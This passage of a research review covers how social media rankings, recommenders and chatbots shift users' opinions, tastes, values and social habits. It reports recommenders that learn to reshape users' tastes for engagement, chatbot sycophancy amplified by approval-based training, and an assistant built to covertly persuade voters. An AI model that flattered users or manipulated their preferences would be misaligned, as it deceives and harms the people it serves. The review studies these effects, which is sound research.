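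Taken together, the alternatives reduced an index of affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between participants' ratings of their own party and the other party narrowed by about 1.5 degrees. They felt warmer towards the other party and cooler towards their own, so a general change in how they used the scale can't explain the narrower gap.

All five estimates showed less polarization, but only two were statistically significant on their own: a reduction of 0.042 standard deviations from both moving outrage down and moving constructive posts up, and 0.044 from adding news. Because all five share one comparison group, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. If that group happened to become unusually polarized, every alternative would seem to reduce polarization.

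The researchers also tested many outcomes. If the rankings had no effect, ten independent tests at the usual 5% threshold would produce at least one false positive about 40% of the time, and the polarization result met only that threshold. But Stray and colleagues had announced beforehand that they would combine the five rankings, and their result is in the same direction as that of Piccardi and colleagues. A small reduction in polarization is more likely than none, but its size is uncertain.

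Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, the 9,386 who kept it for at least a week count as participants, and 3,739 (22% of those who installed it) answered the final survey in January 2025. Dropout was similar in all the groups, and Stray and colleagues found no significant differences between those who left and those who stayed. Even so, people willing to keep an extension for months may respond unusually to what they see. Detecting an effect as small as 0.027 standard deviations would ordinarily require more than 20,000 people per group, so the study relies heavily on comparing people's later answers with their earlier ones.

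The alternative feeds reduced time on Facebook and Reddit by less than 30 seconds a day and increased time on X by about 20 seconds. Participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, especially when the feeds added news or posts that contradicted stereotypes. They also came to trust people in general a little more. The feeds had no significant effect on participants' well-being, knowledge of the news or support for political violence.

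### Effects on a whole platform

Each of these experiments changed the feeds of only a small fraction of a platform's users. If a platform changed its ranking for everyone, users would also see different posts from their friends, and politicians and journalists might write differently to attract attention. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* warns that the Meta experiments could not detect changes in what people choose to post. It also found that posts chosen for engagement made Twitter users feel better about their own political side and worse about the other immediately after reading them.

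Simulations are one way to study a change that affects everyone. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello, 2026) models how Italians retweeted politicians and news outlets between 2018 and 2022. In a simulation where everyone had a chronological feed, users spread their attention over more accounts, and the audiences of different political camps overlapped more.

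The model doesn't include users' opinions, so it can't show whether their attitudes would change. It also assumes that users never retweet an account they did not retweet the month before. That rules out the discovery of new accounts, which may be the main way X's ranked feed has lasting effects.

### Opinions, priorities and values

It is unclear whether the people who switched to X's ranked feed changed what they value. A user who sees one post after another about shoplifting may then rank crime as a more important issue than she did before. Crime may simply be more salient to her, or she may now believe that shoplifting is more common. Her preference has changed only if she cares more about preventing crime even when she thinks there is as much of it as before.

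The survey cannot separate these explanations. Participants were still supposed to be using their assigned feed when they answered, so their answers may reflect issues that were only temporarily on their minds. Attitudes toward Trump and Zelensky can also change when people's beliefs do. People on the ranked feed saw fewer posts from news organizations and more from activists, so they may have learned different things about the investigations and the war.

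Party identification, which is usually more stable, didn't change. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), the philosopher Belén Laspra concludes that the algorithm influenced "specific positions within existing ideological frameworks". The University of St.Gallen suggests that deeper political identities may take longer to shift than the several weeks the experiment lasted. That is possible, but the experiment provides no evidence that they would shift over a longer period.

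Feelings towards the other party may also depend on beliefs. A Democrat who sees fewer hostile posts may conclude that fewer Republicans are hostile, and so like Republicans more. Piccardi and colleagues asked participants about their personal values at the start but not at the end, so they could not tell whether those values had changed. Asking participants about their values again a few months later, and about how hostile they think the other party is, would help separate a change in values from a change in beliefs.

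### What the owners of X intended

The X experiment doesn't establish whether the company's owners intended the effects that the ranked feed had in 2023. Elon Musk bought the company in 2022 and publicly endorsed Trump in 2024. However, Gauthier and colleagues cite earlier research that found Twitter's algorithm favoured right-wing content before Musk owned it. They also note that effects like these depend on a platform owner's preferences, which could change.

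The computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi, also quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, thinks the shift in attitudes may be a by-product of competition for attention. The algorithm promotes posts that get strong reactions, and in the United States in 2023 those posts happened to be more conservative. The large difference in likes between the two feeds fits this explanation, but it would also fit if the company had deliberately boosted conservative posts as well as popular ones.

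Researchers could compare conservative and liberal posts that the ranking system predicts will get equal engagement. If the conservative posts still ranked higher, optimising for engagement would not fully explain the difference. Proving intent would also require the company's internal records, because a ranking can favour one side without anyone intending it to.

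## Recommenders that learn to change their users' tastes

A ranking system can shift its users' opinions simply because the posts that get the most clicks lean one way. In theory, if some tastes are easier to satisfy than others, a recommender system trained to maximize clicks over a long period could also learn to move users towards those tastes, because they would then click more.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) suggests two reasons why tastes might differ in this way. A service may have more material for one taste than for another, and people with strong tastes may react more than people with mild ones.

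### A system that looks ahead

Suppose a user of a video service likes documentaries, but the service has far more true-crime series. It can recommend documentaries, or show her true crime until she prefers it. The figures below are expected clicks per recommendation.

| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match her taste | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| Move her taste | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.2 |

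A short-sighted system maximizes only the next click, so it matches her current taste, which yields 0.6 clicks against 0.4 for changing it. Changing her taste yields more clicks in total (2.2 against 1.8), so a far-sighted system does that instead. Looking just one period beyond the current one would be enough to favor changing her taste, because the first two periods add up to 1.3 clicks for changing it and 1.2 for matching it.

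A recommender can learn to change its users' tastes without having any concept of taste. Companies such as YouTube and Meta have experimented with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a system by trial and error towards sequences of actions that earn a higher total reward. If users who are shown true crime early tend to click more later, training makes the system use that sequence more often. The training measures only clicks, so it doesn't penalize the system even if the user's tastes change completely.

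The example assumes that the user's taste changes. Suppose instead that only a share p of users come to prefer true crime, and that the system goes back to matching the others after the first period. The strategy then earns 0.4 + 2 × (0.9p + 0.6(1 − p)), or 1.6 + 0.6p. That exceeds 1.8 only if more than a third of users change. Whether the incentive matters in practice therefore depends on how easily recommendations change people's tastes, which few experiments measure.

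### Predicting a shift and penalising it

Carroll and colleagues propose that companies estimate how a new recommender would change its users before releasing it. They describe a user's tastes at time t as a list of numbers, u_t, and each item as a matching list, x_t. The item's value to that user is u_t · x_t, calculated by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. The method has four steps.

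1. Train a neural network on records of what a service showed its past users and what they chose. The network must predict each choice by first estimating the user's tastes at that moment, so it also learns how tastes move.
2. Simulate the new recommender. The network estimates a user's tastes, the new recommender offers some items, and the simulated user picks one. That choice joins her history, and the cycle repeats.
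3. Compare the result with two baselines. One is the user's initial tastes, u_0. The other is u_t^rnd, the tastes she would have developed if the service had shown her items at random, which stands in for having no recommender.
4. Train the recommender again, with a penalty for moving users away from these baselines.

The new objective is to maximize the expected sum, over all periods, of

u_t · x_t + ν₁ (u_0 · x_t) + ν₂ (u_t^rnd · x_t)

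Without the last two terms, this objective would be ordinary long-term engagement. Those terms give credit for items that the user would also have valued with her initial tastes, or with the tastes she would have developed without the recommender. The weights ν₁ and ν₂ set how much this credit counts. The penalty for changing her tastes is the loss of that credit.

In the three-period example, suppose the user, with her original taste, would have given the later true-crime series only 0.2 clicks each. Judged by that taste, moving her is worth 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.8, and matching is worth 1.8. With ν₁ = 1 and ν₂ = 0, moving scores 2.2 + 0.8 = 3.0 and matching scores 1.8 + 1.8 = 3.6, so the far-sighted system now leaves her taste alone. Any ν₁ above 0.4 has the same effect.

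Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users, whose true tastes they knew. The scores below are totals over ten choices.

| | Short-sighted, no penalty | Far-sighted, no penalty | Far-sighted, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value by the user's current tastes | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Value by her initial tastes | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Value by her tastes under random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

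The far-sighted system got 31% more engagement than the short-sighted one by driving nearly everyone towards the same tastes. By the end, it was showing people things that would have been worthless to them at the start. The short-sighted system pushed users in the same direction, but less far. The penalty prevented most of the shift and reduced the far-sighted system's engagement by about 30%. A company that sells advertising would probably consider that a serious loss, although Carroll and colleagues call it slight.

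A real company would not know its users' true tastes and would have to rely on the neural network's estimates. In the simulation, the network still ranked the penalised system above the unpenalised one, but it underestimated the unpenalised one's harm. The unpenalised system's true score was −1.09 when judged by the tastes users would have had under random recommendations, but the network estimated it at +2.05.

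Carroll and colleagues also designed the simulation to produce the problem. Its users tended to adopt whatever tastes they expected the service to satisfy, and users with certain tastes were easier to predict, which a far-sighted system could exploit. The researchers acknowledge that not every real service will have these features. Their results show that the method can detect and reduce this kind of shift, but they don't show how often real recommenders cause it.

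The method must also assume how tastes lead to choices. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) cites a formal result that behaviour alone can't reveal both what a person prefers and how rationally she pursues it, which makes such an assumption hard to avoid. Someone who watches true crime until three in the morning may love it, or may be bad at stopping. Two analysts with the same viewing records could therefore disagree about whether her tastes had changed. They could also disagree about whether random recommendations are the right baseline, which is partly a moral question.

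### Retraining without a plan

A short-sighted system can also change its users' tastes, because it keeps learning from people it has already influenced. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath, 2025) analyses this loop mathematically. In its model, the software treats each user's tastes as fixed and updates its estimate of them after every reaction, but each recommendation shifts those tastes slightly towards the item shown.

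A simplified version has two kinds of music, at −1 and +1, and a listener whose taste y lies in between. Once the software has estimated her taste correctly, it recommends the +1 kind with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−2ay))

The number a sets how strongly the software favours its best guess over trying something else. Suppose the listener starts at 0.1, a very slight preference for the +1 kind.

- If a is 0.5, she hears the +1 kind 52.5% of the time. The average position of what she hears is 0.05, which is below her own taste, so she drifts back towards zero.
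- If a is 2, she hears it 60% of the time. The average is now 0.20, which is above her taste, so she drifts upwards. The software notices and recommends still more of it. She settles at about 0.96, when 98% of what she hears is the +1 kind.

If *a* were 2, a listener who started at −0.1 would end up at −0.96. Two people with almost the same taste would end up with opposite tastes, even though the software was only meant to give them what they already liked. Lankireddy and colleagues found the same kind of tipping point in a simulation with three items. When *a* was 7, users ended up with the same tastes wherever they started, but when it was 8, their final tastes depended on their starting points.

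In the single-user model, the software's estimate eventually matches the user's tastes, even though the software wrongly treats those tastes as fixed. A company that checks only how well its system predicts clicks would see nothing wrong, because predictions can be accurate not only when the system has learned what people like but also when people have come to like what it shows them.

Users of the same recommender can also influence each other without being in contact. In one simulation, a user who made only 2% of all visits had a profile much like that of a frequent visitor. The software could not tell the two apart and gave them similar recommendations, so they ended up with similar tastes. When the same user made 49% of the visits, the software learned to distinguish them and their tastes diverged.

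All these results depend on people coming to like what a system shows them. Franklin and colleagues cite psychological research that gives this assumption some support, because it finds that behaviour often comes before a preference and helps to create it. But people also get bored. If hearing more of one kind of music made listeners want the other kind, their tastes would move away from the recommendations and the loop would not push them to extremes.

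### Tastes, exposure and habits on real services

Suppose a listener plays twice as much jazz after a year on a streaming service. She may like jazz more, the service may be offering her less of everything else, or she may have got into the habit of playing whatever comes up first at breakfast. If narrower exposure is the reason, her listening should return to normal once she gets the old mix of recommendations. If it is habit, the change should weaken when her morning routine changes. If she has come to like jazz more, that should show up elsewhere, for example in the concerts she pays for.

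Most experiments on commercial services can't make these distinctions. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on more than 8.5 million Netflix subscribers between February and April 2025. Some kept the recommender as it was at the start, while others received every improvement Netflix made over the 60 days. The improvements increased total viewing and moved some of it from the biggest hits to moderately popular titles.

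Aridor and colleagues, who all worked at Netflix, explain this without any change in taste. In their model, how much a viewer likes each title is fixed, and a recommendation adds a temporary bonus. If she values a hit at 2 and a lesser-known comedy at 1.5, a bonus of 1 for the comedy makes her choose it. Without the recommendation, she would go back to the hit. The model fits the viewing pattern, but the experiment didn't test whether liking stays fixed.

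An experiment on a Chinese short-video platform shows how easily researchers could mistake a change in the recommender system for a change in its users. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) examines a week-long campaign in 2022 to discourage late-night viewing. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded short videos telling people to go to sleep. For a randomly chosen group, the platform ranked these videos higher between 1 and 5 a.m. until each user had received one.

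Late-night use in that group rose by 14.75% during the campaign and was still 3.6% above the comparison group's eight weeks later. Luo and colleagues think the reminders revealed an existing interest rather than changing users' tastes. In their account, some users already liked celebrity videos, but the recommender had rarely offered them any. When these users watched a reminder, the system detected the interest and began to recommend more entertainment.

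The viewing records partly support that account. After the campaign, the recommender offered more of the categories that fans of celebrity videos also tended to watch, such as games and anime. People became slightly more likely to watch almost everything they were offered, with no clear link to celebrity content. If the reminders had given them a new taste for celebrities, they should have become especially likely to watch the categories that celebrity fans watch.

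Luo and colleagues can't rule out that the campaign made people more attached to the platform in general. Some users may also have got into the habit of staying up. The increase in total daily use was no longer detectable after about six weeks, but late-night use stayed higher for at least eight. Better recommendations alone should have increased daytime viewing too.

On a platform that learns, behaviour that outlasts an intervention is weaker evidence that users' preferences changed, because the recommender may still be showing them what it learned to show during the intervention. The accounts that X users kept following prolonged the intervention in a similar way, but those users had chosen to follow them.

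*Breaking the Loop* (2026) compares several ways of getting newer songs onto the YouTube Music homepage. It warns that short experiments miss later effects, because other parts of the recommender adapt to the change and can amplify it or cancel it out. *Calibrated Recommendations* (2025), a survey of methods for matching recommendations to the range of a user's interests, notes that experiments on recommenders often last only a few weeks. It also describes a study of music recommendations in which the level of bias towards popular songs affected what people chose but did not significantly affect how satisfied they were.

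Lankireddy and colleagues cite research on shopping by Gediminas Adomavicius and others, who found that the ratings a site displays can influence how much people like a product when they use it. A change in how much people like a product is closer to a change in taste than a click is. But a shopper who has just seen "4.5 stars" may also give a higher rating without enjoying the product more, much as patients can change how they use a health scale.

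Mathematical models show that recommenders could change users' tastes, with or without planning, if tastes respond to recommendations as assumed. The field experiments show that recommendations change what people watch, sometimes for weeks. But none tested whether people ranked the same options differently afterwards, and none showed a commercial system shifting tastes to get more clicks later.

Large services could run a much better test. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) describes an experiment in which Netflix showed certain kinds of title more often for five weeks, with about a million users in each of eight groups. With groups that large, researchers could detect a difference as small as 0.004 standard deviations. After such an experiment, the company could give everyone recommendations from software that had no record of those five weeks. A few months later, researchers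 could let a sample of each group choose a free film from another service. If people who had been recommended more documentaries still chose more of them, the most likely explanation would be that their tastes had changed.

### Chatbots trained on approval

Chatbot developers often ask people to compare two answers to the same question, then train the chatbot to give more answers like the preferred one. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A chatbot can earn approval by giving better answers, but also by agreeing with what the user already believes. In principle, it could even change the user to be easier to please.

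A chatbot that agrees with its user is like the recommender that matches the viewer's taste in the three-period example. Training encourages the chatbot to change the user only if it also rewards what happens later, such as whether she comes back next week. Ratings of single answers therefore mainly encourage agreement. Williams and colleagues (2024) showed in simulations that training chatbots on user feedback could teach them to manipulate susceptible users.

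Researchers call it sycophancy when a chatbot flatters people or agrees with them when it shouldn't. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model, then withdrew it within days because it was too flattering. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) cites OpenAI's explanation that training had given too much weight to short-term signs of approval. The company also said it would treat such behaviour problems as a reason to block future releases.

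*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* also proves that training increases sycophancy when agreeable answers are overrepresented among the highest-scoring ones. Suppose a user makes a false claim and the chatbot could give ten answers, four of which agree with her. If three of the five highest-scoring answers agree, training towards those five raises the rate of agreement from 40% to 60%. This can happen even if people on average prefer being corrected, as long as a few well-written flattering answers score highest.

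Later studies suggest that human approval is only part of the cause. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, examined three collections of human ratings. In the one where agreement mattered most, raters preferred the more agreeable answer in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, and the rest were ties. In a collection with raters from five countries, the gap was only 1.5 percentage points. Much of the preference for agreement also involved true claims, where agreeing is appropriate.

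When users made invalid claims about morals or relationships, the more agreeable answer led by 23.4 points in a collection of votes from an open website but trailed by 2.3 points in the five-country collection. A chatbot could therefore learn to flatter or to disagree, depending on which group's approval it was trained on.

In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) traced sycophancy through the training of three open models. On one test of flattery and excessive reassurance, SmolLM3 scored 41% after its initial training on general text and 77% after learning to imitate example conversations. Preference training then lowered the score to 74%. Across the three models and three tests, preference training increased sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

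These are small research models, and a company that trains on its own customers' ratings may get a different result. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) notes that one study found sycophancy in models before any training on human feedback, but a later analysis didn't find it in OpenAI's models at that stage. Training on approval can make sycophancy worse, as it did at OpenAI in 2025, but removing approval from training probably wouldn't eliminate it.

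Developers increasingly use other AI models to grade answers, and the grading instructions can have a similar effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose values such as empathy and social harmony that seemed likely to make an automated grader favour agreement. A small model trained with grading instructions that emphasized these values agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than one trained with instructions that played them down.

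Adding a matching profile of the user just before her question had a larger effect, even without further training. Across 14 models, it increased inappropriate agreement by about 7 points. Many chatbots now store information about their users, so this could matter more in practice than the ratings do. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend recruiting a more representative range of raters and checking that training data doesn't reward agreement where users need correcting.

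All these studies score the chatbot's answers, so they can't show whether its users change. A developer could test for the far-sighted incentive by training one version of a chatbot on ratings of single answers and another on whether people return the following month. Researchers would randomly assign users to the two versions and later ask both groups to rate the same answers from an unfamiliar chatbot. If training on return visits had led the second version to make people easier to please, its users should rate weak but flattering answers higher than the other group does.

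## Conversations with AI assistants

Researchers have also run experiments on people who talk to chatbots. In most of these experiments, nobody told the chatbot to change anyone's mind, yet users' value priorities, vocabulary or social lives changed.

### Value priorities after a ten-minute chat

Rahman and colleagues asked 200 American adults to advise three strangers on dilemmas taken from real Reddit posts. One poster could take a better-paid job in another city, but the poster and their partner liked where they lived. Another, aged 18, wanted to become a personal trainer, while his stepfather wanted him to study law for the family's reputation. The third was about to leave a home where money was short and he did most of the caring for a sibling with a learning disability.

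Participants considered one dilemma at a time, writing their advice and then answering 19 items from Schwartz's values questionnaire. Only the second round involved AI. In that round, three groups of 50 discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes before writing. The chatbots were instructed to help people think without recommending an action or promoting any value. A control group of 50 read a fixed AI-written text of about 350 words, which restated the considerations already in the post.

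The main outcome was a single score:

personal focus = average rating of 7 personal items − average rating of 10 social items

The personal items cover achievement, power, independence and enjoyment, and the social items cover security, tradition, conformity and care for others. Each item is rated from 1 to 6. All four groups started slightly on the social side, with scores between −0.47 and −0.29.

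After the chat, personal focus had risen by 0.43 points (0.51 standard deviations) more in the ChatGPT group than in the control group, by 0.38 points (0.46) more in the Claude group and by 0.31 points (0.37) more in the Gemini group. A person who rated three of the seven personal items one point higher would show a rise of 0.43. Most of the shift came from the three items on achievement and power, while ratings of concern for others hardly changed.

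One dilemma later, the chat groups' scores differed from the control group's by between −0.06 and +0.08 points, which chance could easily explain. The third round took only about six minutes, so the effect faded quickly. The control group's score kept rising, which closed about a third of the gap, and the fall in the chat groups' scores closed the rest.

Bowles and Polanía-Reyes would call such a shift state-dependent, like the increase in cheating when a room is dim. It could still matter, because people often consult a chatbot while they are making a decision, and the effects of a decision such as accepting a job last longer than those few minutes. But Rahman and colleagues did not score which option participants recommended, so it is unknown whether the shift affected their advice.

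### Why the chat may have had this effect

An idea someone has just thought about influences her next judgment, and the influence weakens as she thinks about other things. That fits how fast the effect faded, but it doesn't explain why people gave more weight to ambition but not to duty.

The values that chatbots express may explain the direction of the shift, which was much the same for all three. Earlier research has found that commercial chatbots tend to express values typical of rich Western societies, which put more weight on independence and achievement. If the chatbots had said more about the salary than about the partner, they could have tilted the decision without recommending a choice. Counting the considerations on each side in the transcripts would test this.

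Participants may also have persuaded themselves by writing their advice, since people tend to come to believe what they write. Their advice shared 5 to 7 percentage points more of its content words with their own chat than with someone else's chat about the same dilemma. However, participants who reused more of the chatbot's language did not shift more.

The chat groups spent nearly four minutes longer on the second round than the control group, and a live chat could raise considerations missing from the fixed text. The effect may therefore come from more thinking time or new information rather than the conversation itself. A control group that spent the same time reading another participant's transcript would separate these two explanations from the effect of conversation.

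### Chatbot words in human speech

People also pick up words from chatbots. Early versions of ChatGPT greatly overused words such as "delve", "boast" and "meticulous". Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, looked for such words in unscripted speech, where nobody can paste in a chatbot's sentences. For a 2026 revision of the study, they searched 824,634 podcast episodes.

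Researchers estimated how often speakers would have said "delve" if ChatGPT had never appeared, by combining data on other words that ChatGPT did not favour and whose use had followed the same path as "delve" before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. In science and technology podcasts, "delve" was about 44% more common than this estimate between 13 and 18 months after the release (confidence interval 22% to 63%). Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common.

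The rise of "delve" did not last. By 2026 it was an estimated 15% less common in those podcasts than it would have been without ChatGPT, though "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" were still more common. Speakers may have started avoiding "delve" after the press and social media made it famous as a sign of AI writing, but newer versions of ChatGPT also used it less.

Podcasts can't show whether a speaker got a word from a chatbot or from another person who used one. To test direct influence, Yakura and colleagues had 496 people play a picture-guessing game with a chatbot. For each of several objects, the chatbot was randomly assigned one of two names to use, such as "mug" or "cup". After three minutes of arithmetic and pattern puzzles, the players described new pictures aloud with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. Only 15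 players had noticed anything odd about the chatbot's vocabulary.

This is at best indirect evidence about values. Someone who starts calling a cup a mug, or a podcast host who starts saying "delve", may want the same things as before. But the experiment does show that people can pick up a habit from a chatbot without noticing, and some words carry a judgment, such as "thrifty" and "stingy", which can describe the same person. To test whether such words affect values, researchers could have a chatbot use one or the other in a conversation about household budgets, then ask people a week later to divide a sum of money between themselves and a charity.

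### Two weeks without AI

The clearest evidence about social habits comes from an experiment that took AI away from regular users. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and were willing to give up AI for $40 a week. Software blocked more than thirty AI assistants for two weeks in one randomly chosen group and for one day in the other. Few participants treated ChatGPT as a friend before the experiment. About 84% used it mostly for productivity, and relationships and personal reflection made up only 3% of conversation topics.

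| Two-week group compared with one-day group | Difference (s.d.) | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10 | yes |
| Feeling supported by others | +0.10 | yes |
| Contact with people in person | +0.18 | yes |
| Satisfaction with social contact | +0.14 | no |
| Time spent socializing per day | +0.13 | no |

The gap in socializing time grew significantly over the two weeks. The groups did not differ significantly in hours of work, mood or general well-being. Everyone knew how long they had given up AI for, so people in the two-week group may have expected to feel less lonely. Any study of this kind has this weakness, although the control group's one-day break was meant to reduce it.

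A chatbot can have such an effect without criticizing other people. Suppose an office worker can't get a spreadsheet to work. Her colleague at the next desk could help in five minutes, and they would probably end up talking about the weekend. Asking a chatbot takes ten seconds and interrupts nobody. Each time, she chooses the chatbot because it is easier, without considering the conversation she misses. After a hundred spreadsheets, she knows her colleague less well without having decided to.

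Some participants described the reverse. In 8% of the two-week group's written answers, people said they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues for help they would otherwise have got from AI. Others said they had more free time or were less distracted in company. But in 42% of the answers, people reported little or no change.

In the notation used for the late parents, the chatbot changes X, the options open to the office worker, but it need not change her preferences. The trial supports this reading. People saw more of each other soon after the easier option disappeared, so they had apparently not stopped wanting company.

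However, the trial can detect only effects that reverse within two weeks of stopping AI use. On X, switching the ranked feed off did not undo the effects of switching it on. Long-standing users of AI may likewise have lost friendships that take more than two weeks to rebuild. Loneliness fell more among people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer, while the time they spent on it each day made no difference. That would fit habits that build up slowly, but people who signed up early may also differ in other ways.

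### Flattering advice

Some chatbots side with their users in personal conflicts. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), 800 people each discussed a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot that either endorsed their actions or did not. On seven-point scales, those whose actions were endorsed rated themselves 1.03 points more in the right and 0.49 points less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again.

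The flattering chatbot mentioned the other person and their point of view less often. A user who has heard only her own side may believe she did nothing wrong and still value fairness as much as before. Cheng and colleagues also asked these questions right after the chat, so the effect might have faded as quickly as the one on value priorities.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, ran a much longer experiment. They assigned 1,364 American adults to a flattering chatbot, a neutral one, one that challenged them, or none. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks about personal matters such as whether to end a friendship. Compared with the neutral group, the flattering group

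- was less satisfied with its real-world social contact, at 5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale (0.20 s.d.),
- preferred friends and family over the chatbot as advisers by a margin that was 0.37 points smaller, and
- felt almost as well understood by the chatbot as by other people, with a gap of 0.13 points instead of 0.56.

People in the two groups spent about the same amount of time with others but rated it differently. Their standards may have changed, as patients' standards sometimes do when they rate their health, but here the higher standard may itself be the harm. A woman used to instant understanding from an AI assistant may find her sister slow to grasp the point, even though her sister listens as well as she ever did.

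In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues tested another possibility, that flattery turned people against the friends and relatives they were discussing. They found that one flattering conversation did not make people blame the other person more. This is in slight tension with the earlier result on quarrels, but a person can feel more in the right without thinking worse of her opponent.

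The three-week experiment probably shows flattery's influence at its strongest, because the researchers chose topics on which users might be about to do something unwise, where agreement and neutrality differ most. Satisfaction with social contact was an exploratory outcome, so that finding needs to be replicated. Participants in the experiment could not choose their chatbot. When 500 other people tried all three styles without labels, 55% wanted to continue with the flattering one, mainly because they found it understanding and easy to talk to. Few of them thought its advice was the most objective.

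### A month with a friendly chatbot

Ms. A, the patient on pramipexole, felt driven to eat food she no longer enjoyed. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues looked for a milder form of this split between wanting and liking in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025). They made five versions of a chatbot by adjusting the internal activity of an open model. The coldest was formal and distant. The warmest joked, claimed to have feelings and tried to build a relationship. For four weeks, 2,028 British adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday.

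On a scale from 0 to 100, people found the warm versions of the chatbot 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Over the same month, sadness at the end of conversations increased in all groups, but faster with the warm versions. Users of the warm versions also finished with a stronger wish for future AI companionship, by 5.8 points (confidence interval 3.2 to 8.5). People liked moderately warm chatbots most and found overly affectionate ones less appealing.

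Most of the rise in sadness came in the final week and may partly reflect the approaching end of the study, when participants would lose the chatbot. The wish for future companionship is better evidence of a changed preference. In a separate study, 1,506 people from the same pool had one conversation and answered the same questions a month later. The chatbot's warmth made no detectable difference to what they wanted. A lasting effect on the wish for companionship, if there is one, seems to require repeated use.

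Kirk and colleagues classed 23% of participants as showing signs of dependency because they liked the chatbot less over the month but grew sadder about parting from it. That figure alone is weak evidence of dependency. Liking fell for 41% of participants and sadness rose for 68%, so about 28% would show both by chance if the two changes were unrelated. The comparison between versions of the chatbot is more informative. For every 23 people who got a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more showed the pattern.

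People who used a warm chatbot for four weeks did not become less lonely, anxious or depressed than people who used a cold one. But the review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes one experiment in which talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as well as talking to a human stranger, and a six-week study in which a wellness chatbot improved students' well-being. It also describes an experiment in which texting a randomly chosen student every day reduced loneliness more than texting a chatbot did.

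These findings conflict less than they seem to. A chat can cheer someone up for an evening without easing their loneliness a month later. The comparison groups also differ, since Kirk and colleagues compared warm chatbots with cold ones, whereas the student study compared a chatbot with no chatbot. Both results could be right if any regular conversation helps a little.

In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk with a chatbot about relationships on five consecutive days. Some of the chatbots could draw on earlier conversations or the user's answers to a long questionnaire, and others had no such information. How close people felt to the chatbot and how useful they found it depended mainly on how many days they had used it, and the chatbot's information about them seemed to matter less. But everyone in the study talked to a chatbot, so part of the change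 over the five days may come from getting used to the daily routine.

### Deliberate persuasion as a yardstick

It is hard to judge whether 0.1 or 0.4 standard deviations is a large effect without knowing how much a chatbot can change people's views when it is designed to. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built an AI assistant and recruited 3,160 registered voters to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, the assistant spent eight weeks arguing against some users' views on a universal basic income, a regular payment to everybody. It did so only when the subject fitted the conversation, and without disclosing that it was designed to persuade them. Another group used the normal assistant for those eight weeks and then had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

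| | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitude | 0.034 s.d. (0.00 to 0.07) | 0.36 s.d. (0.31 to 0.41) |
| Shift in support for a $1,500 monthly payment | 1 percentage point (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 percentage points (17 to 25) |

The assistant brought up basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of users never saw it mentioned, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. This rarity doesn't fully explain the weak result, because the estimated effect was still only 0.07 standard deviations among people who heard the argument because of their assignment. The argument was also much weaker as a passing remark in a chat about rent than as a whole conversation about the policy.

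The two columns also differ in timing. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect as soon as it ended, when any effect is likely to be largest, but most of the covert remarks were days or weeks old by the time they measured the effect of those. Being in the covert group had an effect of 0.10 standard deviations among users whose chats had an opening in the last 24 hours, and 0.06 among those with an opening in the last seven days. Velez and colleagues made this comparison after seeing the data, but it suggests that the effect of each remark soon faded.

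The temporary shift in value priorities, 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations, was at least as large as the effect of an open attempt to persuade. Both effects were measured within minutes. The comparison is rough because a standard deviation of value priorities is not equivalent to a standard deviation of opinion about basic income.

The effects of flattery on satisfaction (0.20) and of giving up AI on loneliness (0.10) were smaller, but still several times the effect of eight weeks of covert political argument. This may be because covert argument is possible only when a relevant subject comes up, whereas a flattering tone or a quick answer can affect nearly every conversation.

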